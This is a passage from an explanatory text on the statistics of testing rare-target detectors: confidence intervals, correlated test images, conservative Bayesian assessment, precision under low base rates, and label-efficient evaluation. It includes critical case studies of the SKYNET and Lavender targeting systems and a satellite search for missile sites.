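The binomial formula partly supports both sides. If one bullet in ten would penetrate, a design had a 12% chance of passing the old test and has about an 8% chance of passing the new one, so the new test is stricter on designs this weak. If the true rate is one in 20, the chance of passing rises from 36% to about 94%. Slaughter was therefore right that some designs the Army used to reject would now usually pass. Whether they should pass depends on how much risk is acceptable, which statistics can't settle. The agency faces the same choice with its detector but lacks the images for the larger test.

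The larger helmet test also covered more conditions. The Army's 20 shots hit only four helmets, all the same size, and the National Research Council reports that each one represented a different environmental condition.

### Many images of few vehicles

The binomial model fails in the same way when a test set contains many images of the same vehicle. If the detector misses a launcher because of its paint scheme, it will probably miss the launcher again in the next frame, so the second frame adds little information.

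Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 if results on two images of the same vehicle are no more alike than results on different vehicles, and 1 if the detector always finds a vehicle in all its images or in none. Suppose there are m images of each vehicle, and the result on any one image has variance σ². The average over a vehicle's images combines m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by m². Its variance is therefore

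(σ² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the images were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would carry as much information.

Suppose a test set has 400 frames of eight vehicles, 50 frames each, and the correlation ρ between frames of the same vehicle is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the frames are worth about 400 ÷ 25.5 ≈ 16 independent images. A detector that finds its target in 360 of the 400 frames seems to have a recall between 87% and 93%, but finding it in 14 of 16 independent images would give a range of 62% to 98%. Filming the same vehicles for longer would barely help, because at this correlation eight vehicles can never be worth more than 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 images. Spreading the 400 frames evenly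 over 16 vehicles would nearly double the effective number, to 31.

The agency's 40 images might show only 15 different launchers. If the ten test images show four of the launchers and ρ is again 0.5, those ten images count as about six independent images.

The effect can be large in civilian tests too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. He found that the standard error was about three times as large when he allowed for questions sharing a passage as when he treated every question as independent. The test was therefore about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions.

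Miller's correction estimates the correlation from the results, which works well with hundreds of passages. With few groups there is too little data to estimate it, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were too narrow. A Bayesian model that included the grouping did much better. A cruder option for eight vehicles is to choose one image of each at random and discard the rest. If the detector found all eight, the exact interval would be 63% to 100%.

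### Splitting the results by condition

Commanders want to know whether a detector works as well in snow as it does on average. Suppose that of the 20 test launchers, five are on dry ground, five in snow, five in woodland and five under nets. If the detector finds all five on dry ground, the interval for dry ground is 48% to 100%. If it finds three of the five in snow, the interval for snow is 15% to 95%. These intervals overlap so much that the test can't show whether snow affects the detector's performance.

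Small groups can also make a detector seem weaker in one condition when it isn't. If true recall were 90% in all four conditions, there would still be a 29% chance that the detector missed at least two of the five launchers in at least one of them. Developers might then spend months trying to fix a nonexistent problem with snow.

Claiming 90% recall separately for each of four conditions requires 4 × 29 = 116 launchers, with no misses. Three kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and the presence or absence of a net combine to make 18 conditions, which require 522 launchers. Civilian tests have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues point to FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems written by expert mathematicians in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

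But a single average can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of conditions. If recall is 90% on dry ground and 50% in snow, a test with 18 dry images and two snowy ones will give about 86% on average. On a winter operation with equal numbers of each, recall would be 70%. With so few images, the agency should probably pick the one or two conditions that matter most to its planned use, collect launchers there first, and state that it has not tested the others.

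### Comparing two detectors

Suppose detector A finds 18 of the 20 launchers and detector B finds 15. The launchers that both find, or both miss, don't help to choose between them. If A alone finds four launchers and B alone finds one, the comparison depends on those five. If the detectors were equally good, each of the five would be as likely to be found by A alone as by B alone. A split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would then happen 37.5% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that A is better.

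For the result to fall below the usual 5% threshold, the detectors would have to disagree on at least six images, all in A's favour. On 20 images, that is a difference of 30 percentage points. Developers regularly choose between detectors on much smaller differences.

Testing both detectors on the same images still helps, because an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. In an example from Miller, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for small comparisons, partly because they give the probability that one model is better. A simple version that ignores the pairing gives an 88% probability that A is better. That might be enough to choose a detector for further work, since a wrong choice does little harm at that stage, but it doesn't show that A is good enough to use.

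Testers can sometimes use fewer images by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. *System comparison procedures for automatic target recognition systems* develops a test of this kind, with stopping rules that account for the repeated checks.

### Using the same test set again

Developers who don't like a test result usually change the detector and test it again. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose they submit ten versions, each with a true recall of 90%, to the 29-image test. Each version has a 4.7% chance of passing, and if the versions' mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 38%.

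One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% risk by the number of versions. With ten versions, each must pass a test that a detector with 90% recall would pass only 0.5% of the time. That test needs 51 images instead of 29, since ln(0.005) ÷ ln(0.9) is about 50.3. The total risk stays within 5% even if the versions make similar mistakes.

The correction for ten versions doesn't hold if the developers see which images they missed. They can then add pictures of similar scenes to the training set, or move the threshold until the two missed launchers score just above it. The next score will mostly measure how well they fixed those two images. If testers only report "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass, the developers learn very little from each attempt, and the correction still works. The risk of such tuning is one reason for an independent test set, which developers never see. The Department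 of Defense guidebook mentions splitting the test data again to create one, but that would leave the agency with at most six images on each side of the split. Finding six out of six supports a recall of only 61%.

### Cross-validation

In cross-validation, developers train several networks and hold out a different group of images to test each one, as Cannaday and colleagues did with their missile sites. If developers split 40 launcher images into five groups of eight, they can train each of five networks on 32 images and test it on the other eight, which gives 40 results instead of ten. If the networks find 36 of the 40 launchers, the binomial interval is 76% to 97%.

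That interval is usually too narrow. Any two of the five networks share 24 of their 32 training images, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can use a single cross-validation to estimate the uncertainty without bias in all cases. The cross-validation result also describes these five networks, not the one the agency deploys, which will probably be trained on all 40 images.

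To avoid overstating performance, developers should keep all images of the same launcher in one group, so that a network is not tested on a vehicle it was trained on. They should also avoid using the 40 test results to make design choices, such as picking a threshold, because those results would then be validation results. Instead, they can repeat the split within each set of 32 training images, choose the threshold there, and only then test on the remaining eight.

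Cross-validation is a good way to compare training methods when there is little data. It can't replace an independent test, because the developers have handled all the images and any quirk of the archive, such as the gravel pads, affects every group.

### Bayesian testing

None of the methods so far use what the agency knew before the test. A Bayesian test starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible recall before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior treats every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the model then finds all n launchers in the test, the probability that its recall is at least r is 1 − r^(n + 1). To be 95% sure that recall is at least 90%, testers need 28 images with no misses, one fewer than under the no-miss rule.

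A more optimistic prior would reduce the number, but priors are hard to justify. Engineers might be able to defend the statement "we are 80% confident that this detector misses no more than 2% of launchers", but they can rarely defend a complete curve that gives a probability to every possible recall. A curve chosen for mathematical convenience will contain assumptions that nobody has examined. These would hardly matter with thousands of test images, but with ten they can determine the answer.

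Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to solve this problem. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for critical software such as nuclear protection systems, and Strigini, Zhao and others later extended it. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior that gives the claim the least support out of all those that fit these beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. In their version, the assessor has confidence θ (theta) that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some looser limit p. If n tests produce no failures, the least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates. A system that meets the goal only just meets it, with a failure rate of exactly ε. One that doesn't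 meet the goal has a failure rate just above p, where it breaks the limit but is hardest to catch. The confidence that the claim is true is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the claim for the launcher detector is a recall of at least 90% (p = 0.10) and the goal is 98% (ε = 0.02). With θ = 0.8, the odds before testing are 4 to 1 in favour of the claim. Each launcher found multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or 1.089. After ten launchers with no misses, the odds are 9.4 to 1, a confidence of 90%. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 19 launchers with no misses.

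| Prior confidence in 98% recall | Confidence in 90% recall after finding 10 of 10 | Launchers needed for 95% confidence, no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 61 |
| 50% | 70% | 35 |
| 80% | 90% | 19 |
| 90% | 95% | 9 |
| 95% | 98% | 0 |

A single miss greatly reduces confidence. Suppose the assessor with θ = 0.8 also believes that no detector of this kind could miss fewer than one launcher in 1,000. If the detector finds nine of ten, the confidence drops from 90% to about 9%. The least favourable prior is now one in which good detectors are nearly perfect, so a miss almost certainly came from a bad one.

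### Does the prior carry the conclusion?

The main objection to this method is that the result depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. In the table, the same ten images give a confidence of 70% or 95%, depending on that prior belief, and an assessor who starts at 95% doesn't need to test at all. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a manufacturer with a strong prior belief needs 69 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A manufacturer with a weak prior belief needs 476 million. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million.

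They reply that the method at least forces assessors to state the belief, so that others can challenge it. It adds no hidden optimism, and it can require more testing than the classical calculation when the belief is weak. It never supports a claim of performance better than the engineering goal, no matter how many tests the system passes. They want assessors to base the belief on the proportion of similar systems, put through similar checks, that turned out to be this good.

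This answers the complaint about hidden assumptions, but the agency still has to find a track record to base θ on. Suppose it has built 20 earlier detectors for common vehicles by the same process, and large tests later showed that 16 of them had at least 98% recall. That suggests θ = 0.8, but the 95% interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 56% to 94%. With θ = 0.56 the agency would need 32 launchers, more than the 29 it would need without any prior belief. Common vehicles also come with thousands of training images, so their detectors' record overstates what to expect from a detector trained on 24. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise describes the method as making road testing feasible only where confidence is already fairly high. For a rare target, the agency would do better to report the whole table than a single row.

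### Credit for tests in other conditions

A related method lets tests under earlier conditions replace some of the tests needed under new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has completed its winter tests without a failure and now has to operate in summer. They assume 80% confidence that its failure rate meets a strict goal in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter tests replace only about 120 summer tests, and each further winter test adds less.

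Even this exchange rate holds only for a move to easier conditions. An agency that has tested its detector on dry ground can't assume that snow is no worse, and doubt about this can greatly increase the testing needed. In a similar example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough to support the safety claim there. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% it needs 170 million, because the assessor has no direct belief about safety in the second city and must rely on this weak comparison alone.

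The formulas also assume that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that if an assessor doubts this, a long run of passes could eventually lower confidence, unless the assessor had enough confidence to begin with. This is because a mediocre detector can also pass many tests in a row if each test nearly repeats the one before. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) adds that even small departures from independence can matter. Frames from a single drone flight are far from independent, so testers should group them by vehicle before using any of these formulas.

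Records from earlier use also need enough detail. If a log records only that the detector was wrong 12 times, assessors can't tell whether it missed 12 launchers or raised 12 false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

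## Searching for a few targets in a large population

The earlier search had a precision of only 0.2% because there were five launchers per million chips. Before a search starts, an agency can work out how much the rarity of targets will reduce precision.

### From recall to precision

Suppose the agency searches one million image tiles, each covering a separate square of ground, and 20 of them contain a launcher. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

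1. It finds 90% of the 20 launchers, which is 18.
2. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,980 tiles, which is about 1,000.
3. It therefore flags about 1,018 tiles. Its precision is 18 ÷ 1,018, or 1.8%.

The general formula comes from the same steps. If a share p of N tiles contain a target, a detector with recall r and false alarm rate f makes r × p × N real detections and f × (1 − p) × N false ones. Dividing the real detections by the total cancels N and leaves the precision formula given earlier. Dividing the real detections by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

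real detections ÷ false alarms = (recall ÷ false alarm rate) × (targets ÷ non-targets)

The first ratio depends on the detector and is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900 here. The second depends on what is being searched and is about 1 in 50,000. Multiplying them gives 0.018, or about 56 false alarms for each launcher detected. The first ratio would have to be 50,000 for half the detections to be real.

| Change to the example | Real detections | False alarms | Precision |
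|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Recall of 100% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| False alarm rate of 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 200 launchers | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 2 launchers | 1.8 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

Perfect recall hardly helps, while a lower false alarm rate helps a lot. The last two rows are a problem because the agency doesn't know how many launchers there are, which is partly why it is searching. It can't work this out from the number of detections either, because even if false alarms were independent, their number would typically vary by about 32 from one search to another, which is more than the 18 real detections.

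Arp and colleagues call ignoring this arithmetic the base rate fallacy, and found it in a tenth of the security papers they reviewed. In their survey, 77% of the authors who responded thought the fallacy was common in the field.

### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a harder search than this when it looked for al-Qaeda couriers among phone users in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of 20 leaked NSA slides from June 2012, describes an experiment that began with seven known couriers' phones and ended with a search of about 55 million phones. The experiment used 80 features that summarised records of where and how people used their phones. In these records, for example, the couriers travelled more than typical phone users.

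The analysts tested the method on each of the seven couriers' phones in turn. They trained on the other six and compared the excluded phone's score with the scores of random Pakistani phones. They assumed that no random phone belonged to a courier. This was reasonable because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would include only about two of them.

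The analysts' first method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones similar to that average, much like the prototype method described earlier. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. Earlier experiments had gone better, but performance fell when they compared the couriers with phones that had also stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

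They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. To get more training examples, they also searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in those reports, and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns.

| Method | Training examples of couriers | False alarm rate with half the couriers missed | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
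|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Similarity to the average | Known couriers | 20% | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The false alarm rates are less precise than they look, because they depend on the seven couriers as well as the 100,000 phones over which the analysts counted them. Finding four of seven couriers gives a 95% interval for recall of 18% to 90%. The threshold was the median courier's score, and about 180 random phones scored higher. The analysts also reported an average based on each courier's rank, which implies that the best-scoring courier ranked in the top nine. With ranks spread so widely, another seven couriers could easily have produced a very different false alarm rate.

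The extra training examples lowered the false alarm rate but slightly worsened the rank-based average. There were so few couriers that a change in the rank of one or two could explain the worse average. The analysts had also chosen the extra examples partly for their travel patterns, which was bound to favour people who travelled in the expected way.

The last two columns are weak evidence too. The slides describe the results for the top 100 as a sevenfold and then a 46-fold improvement over chance, but the first is based on a single phone and the second on six. The NSA could have been watching those phones for reasons unrelated to couriers. Some may have been among the training examples, since phone numbers in intelligence reports are likely to be under surveillance already.

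Critics focused on two problems. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the assessment was "completely bullshit" if the NSA had used the same records for both (Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016)). The first objection is sound. The second doesn't apply to the couriers, because the analysts held each one out of training in turn, but it could apply to the random phones, because the slides don't make clear whether the 100,000 used for training were also used for testing.

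The other objection was about scale. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) reports a calculation that a false-positive rate of 0.18% among 55 million people would flag nearly 99,000 innocent people. The lower rate, 0.008%, would still flag 4,400. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers and the NSA found half of them, precision would be 0.5% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower.

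That arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show what happened to the people flagged. It came from *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, an Ars Technica article by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup, which linked SKYNET to drone strikes. The article cited a former NSA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata", but the remark was not specifically about SKYNET. Martin Robbins of the Guardian disputed the link, as Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes. The argument against the link is that couriers lead to the people they work for, so an agency would want to follow them, not kill them.

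Other NSA slides support the view that the output was a lead for analysts. The American Civil Liberties Union's summary, *SKYNET* (2015), lists "analytic triage" as one of the programme's three processes, after automated analysis. The courier slides also rank phones, so analysts could have started with the top 500 instead of looking at 99,000. Neither set of slides shows a strike based on a SKYNET score, so while the published evidence supports the claim that the method would flag thousands of innocent people, it does not support the claim that they were killed because of it.

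A false lead can still harm someone. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. The slide also gives his number in a US terrorism database, so the accusation probably didn't come from the classifier. A reporter who covers militants may well travel the way their couriers do, and more of the same phone records would not distinguish the two.

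### Lavender and the 90% figure

Israel's Lavender system reportedly searched a smaller population with many more targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the system rated almost everyone in the Gaza Strip from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the Israeli military rejects its central claims.

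About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had flagged. They judged 90% to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

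The 90% figure is an estimate of precision. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct matches, the 95% interval would be about 86% to 93%. Between 2,600 and 5,200 of the 37,000 people would then have been wrongly marked.

At exactly 90% precision, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people, or about 0.16% of everyone in Gaza who was not a militant. This is close to SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.18%. Lavender's reported precision is far higher than SKYNET's mainly because militants made up perhaps 1 or 2% of people in Gaza, whereas couriers were a tiny fraction of phone users in Pakistan.

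The estimate applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose 20,000 people scored above the original threshold, of whom 90% were militants, and lowering it added 17,000 people, of whom 60% were militants. Overall precision would fall to 76%, but the army's recorded test result would still be 90%.

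The 90% figure also depends on who counted as a correct match. Abraham describes it once as the share affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could count as a correct match under the first definition but not the second. If 15% of the people judged correct had only civilian jobs, precision for fighters would be about 77%.

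The training data reportedly had the same flaw. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. Checkers who used the same loose definition would have marked the resulting mistakes as correct. Other reported errors involved relatives of militants, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned.

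Checking only flagged people can't measure recall, and neither can labelling only the launcher chips that a detector picks. If 90% of the 37,000 flags were correct, Lavender flagged 33,300 militants. Its recall was 95% if Gaza had 35,000 militants and 67% if it had 50,000, but the check would have found 90% of flags correct in both cases.

To estimate recall, the army would also have to check people whom Lavender had not flagged. A random sample of 500 of these people would contain about four militants if there were 50,000 militants in Gaza, and probably none if there were 35,000, so the army would have to check thousands. It would be less work to compile a list of militants from other sources and see what share Lavender had flagged. However, militants already known to other sources may be easier to find than the rest.

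The Israeli military says Lavender is not this kind of system. In an April 2024 statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. A longer IDF statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, adds that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike.

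The denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained on video. In it, the head of an Israeli military intelligence AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions. Abraham doesn't quote him naming Lavender.

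Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) says that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Neither source establishes how carefully analysts examined each person, which is the main point in dispute. The military has not published the sample, the criteria for a match or the records of later checks, so outsiders can't verify the 90% figure or tell how many errors analysts caught before a strike.

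### The missile sites in south-east China

The best-documented and least controversial of these searches is the University of Missouri study that Cannaday and colleagues later built on. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*. They trained a network on images of 94 missile sites elsewhere in China and 376 images of nearby ground without missile sites. Shifting, rotating and flipping these images produced almost 4.5 million training images, but they still showed only 94 sites.

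The team then searched about 88,600 square kilometres of south-east China, divided into 19.7 million overlapping image chips. The network flagged 9,278 chips, and merging neighbouring ones left 2,079 candidate sites. (Cannaday and colleagues give the same figure for the number of chips their own network flagged, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) All 16 known sites were among the candidates, so precision was about 0.8%, lower than in the one-million-tile example.

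The network was tested on too few empty images to predict this workload. In cross-validation it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the 376 empty images, equivalent to one image. The exact 95% interval for one in 376 runs from about 0.007% to 1.5%, which over 19.7 million chips means anywhere from 1,300 to 290,000 false detections. The team used a stricter threshold for the real search, but the test set was too small to predict the number of false detections at that threshold either.

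To measure the time saved, the researchers first had three students with experience of satellite images, but not of missile sites, search the area without the network. They took 60 hours on average and found 15, 12 and 14 of the 16 sites. Four novices then reviewed the network's candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or just over a second per candidate, with nearly the same accuracy (an F1 of about 90%). After adjusting for a small difference in the area covered, the researchers estimated that the review was about 81 times faster than the unaided search.

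Those 42 minutes exclude the time spent building the training set and running the network, which took about 13 hours to process the area. Fourteen of the 16 known sites came from a public list and the students found the other two, so a site that both had missed would not count against the network. The network flagged every known site, but an F1 of about 90% means that the novices still missed some or accepted some false ones.

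Cannaday and colleagues later reduced the false alarms by looking for parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles. The 101 sites in their training set contained 2,733 examples of launcher vehicles alone. Combining the detections of these parts removed more than 85% of the remaining errors without losing any of the 16 sites.

The one-million-tile example shows how much a second source of evidence can help. Suppose a second detector looks for wheel tracks in the 1,018 flagged tiles, and finds them beside 90% of the launchers and in 5% of the false alarms. About 16 launchers and 50 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 1.8% to 24%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. Testers have to measure the 5% rate on the first detector's false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on random empty ground, because a long truck that the first detector mistakes for a launcher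 also leaves tracks.

### Why people are harder to check

A precision of 0.8% was acceptable in the missile search because a person could reject most candidates at a glance. The sites usually have four to six launch pads arranged around a centre, and a reviewer can see in the image whether they are there. If the reviewer is unsure, a colleague can look at the same image, or a satellite can photograph the spot again next week. A wrong candidate takes a second to reject and harms no one on the ground.

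An analyst can't tell from phone records alone whether somebody is a courier. The analyst has to find other evidence, such as intercepted calls or an informant's report, and gathering it can intrude on an innocent person's life. The search may also be inconclusive, because finding no link to al-Qaeda doesn't prove that there is none. Even with full information, two analysts could disagree about whether a part-time helper counts as a member.

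These checks take far longer. If each person took one working day to check, one analyst would need about 18 working years to clear SKYNET's 4,400 expected false alarms, and about 400 to clear 99,000. Checking Lavender's 37,000 people would take nearly 150 working years at that rate, compared with about 206 hours at the reported 20 seconds each. An army that wants thousands of targets within weeks can't check each person that thoroughly, so it has to accept fewer targets or more mistakes.

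Mobile launchers are somewhere in between. An analyst who spends a minute on each of the 1,018 flagged tiles finishes in 17 hours, and the image contains most of the evidence needed. But a launcher may drive away before a satellite can photograph the place again. If the second image shows no launcher, the agency cannot tell whether the first detection was a false alarm or a real launcher that had moved.

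## Measuring performance with fewer expert labels

An analyst who checks all 1,018 tiles flagged in the one-million-tile search will know the detector's precision exactly, but will learn nothing about the launchers it missed. Those are among the other 998,982 tiles, which would take nearly 1,400 hours to label at five seconds each.

Labelling tiles at random hardly helps. A random sample of 1,000 from the million tiles contains 0.02 launchers on average, so about 98% of such samples contain none. Suppose the analyst labels 3,000 of the tiles the detector did not flag and finds no launcher. By the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 of the unflagged tiles could still contain a launcher, or about 1,000 missed launchers in total. The detector found 18, so its recall could be anywhere from 1.8% to 100%.

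To show that recall is at least 80%, testers would have to rule out five missed launchers, because finding 18 out of 23 gives a recall of only 78%. For 95% confidence, they would have to label about 450,000 tiles that the model had not flagged and find no launchers.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a general formula for the variance of a recall estimate based on n random labels:

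variance = recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (n × prevalence)

If recall is 90%, a standard error of five percentage points requires n × prevalence, the number of launchers in the sample, to be 0.09 ÷ 0.0025 = 36. The whole search area has only 20. The matching formula for accuracy doesn't include prevalence, so random labels measure accuracy well, but that is little help when targets are rare.

### Stratified sampling

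Testers can use the detector's own scores to decide where to look. In stratified sampling, they divide the tiles into groups by score, label a random sample from each group and scale up the results:

estimated launchers = sum over groups of (tiles in the group × launchers found ÷ tiles labelled)

Suppose both missed launchers scored between 0.5 and 0.9, just below the threshold.

| Detector score | Tiles | Tiles labelled | Launchers found | Estimated launchers |
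|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1,018 | 1,018 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Below 0.5 | 996,982 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The testers again label 3,000 undetected tiles, but this time they find both missed launchers and correctly estimate recall at 90%. The guarantee is weaker than before, though, because there could still be about 3,000 launchers among the low-scoring tiles even if the testers find none in the 1,000 they label. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the testers' reasons for believing that launchers rarely score below 0.5. That belief would be wrong if netted launchers scored 0.05.

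How labels are split between groups matters a great deal. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of estimating how people would rate the output of language models. Their main comparisons used human labels for a quarter of each dataset (162 to 717 labels). They sorted the items into ten bins by automatic score and gave each bin labels in proportion to its size. Using the scores again to correct the resulting estimate lowered the mean squared error by only 1.00 to 5.27%. A more elaborate method, which chose which items to label as it went along, beat random selection for 18 of 19 question-answering systems but beat simple stratification for only four.

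That is a good argument for simple stratification when the outcome is common, such as which of two answers people prefer. For launchers, proportional allocation would be a mistake, because only about six of the 3,000 labels would go to tiles scoring between 0.5 and 0.9. Liu and colleagues also found that unequal allocation can increase the error when human judgements vary among items with confident scores. The same problem arises in a launcher search if the low-scoring tiles contain netted launchers.

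### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each tile its own chance p of being labelled, usually a higher one if its score is higher. Each launcher found then counts as 1 ÷ p launchers:

estimated launchers = sum of 1 ÷ p over all launchers found

estimated recall = sum of 1 ÷ p over detected launchers found ÷ sum of 1 ÷ p over all launchers found

Suppose the testers label every detection, half of the tiles scoring between 0.5 and 0.9, and one in 1,000 of the remaining tiles. That takes about 3,000 labels. On average they find one of the two missed launchers, which counts as two, so they estimate 20 launchers and a recall of 90%. If they find both, they estimate a recall of 82%, and if they find neither, 100%.

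If the example also includes a netted launcher that scores 0.05, the testers will miss it 999 times in 1,000. The other time, they will count it as 1,000 launchers and estimate recall at below 2%. The estimated number of launchers is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats is correct. But an agency that runs the test only once will almost certainly leave out the netted launcher. If low-scoring tiles had no chance of selection, even the average would be wrong, so Marchant and Rubinstein require a nonzero chance for every item that could affect the result.

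Their own method picks items in batches and uses the labels from each batch to choose the next. They tested it on seven public datasets, including ones for detecting card fraud and matching duplicate records. One dataset had 53,753 pairs of product records, of which about 50 were true matches. On it, random sampling and proportional stratification both had at least ten times the mean squared error of the importance sampling methods. Mean squared error normally falls in proportion to the number of labels, so they would need roughly ten times as many labels to be as accurate. After 2,000 labels, the new method was the best or joint best on five of the other six datasets. But the rarest class in these tests made up about one item in 3,400, compared with one tile in 50,000 here.

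Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, applied importance sampling to satellite images. They counted buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, using a detector that was off by about 136% on its own. People counted the damaged buildings in a sample of the 113 images, chosen in proportion to the detector's counts, and the method corrected the detector's total:

estimated total = detector's total × average of (true count ÷ detector's count)

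This method reached a 20% error with about a third of the images that random sampling needed. Perez and colleagues estimate that it cuts labour twelvefold, because checking a detector's box takes about nine seconds, while drawing and checking a new one takes 34.5 seconds. Analysts looking for missed launchers can't save time this way, since a missed launcher has no box to check.

However, in a second experiment, on counting birds in weather radar images, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true count at most about 80% of the time. A few items with very large weights can dominate the result, and an estimate from a sample that happens to contain none of them looks more precise than it is.

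### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose test items one at a time, using the labels collected so far. The aim is to estimate a model's average loss, for example by counting 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Ideally, the chance of picking an item would be proportional to its loss. Nobody knows the loss before labelling the item, so a second model, called a surrogate, predicts it. Each label then gets a weight:

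weight of label m = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

N is the number of items, M is the total number of labels the testers will buy, and q is the method's chance of picking this item at step m. Under random selection, every weight is 1. With 1,000 items and 50 labels, a first item five times as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of 0.24, and one a fifth as likely gets 4.8. The average of weight × loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's loss on all 1,000 items. The weights remove active learning's bias towards hard items, which otherwise makes its labels a poor test set.

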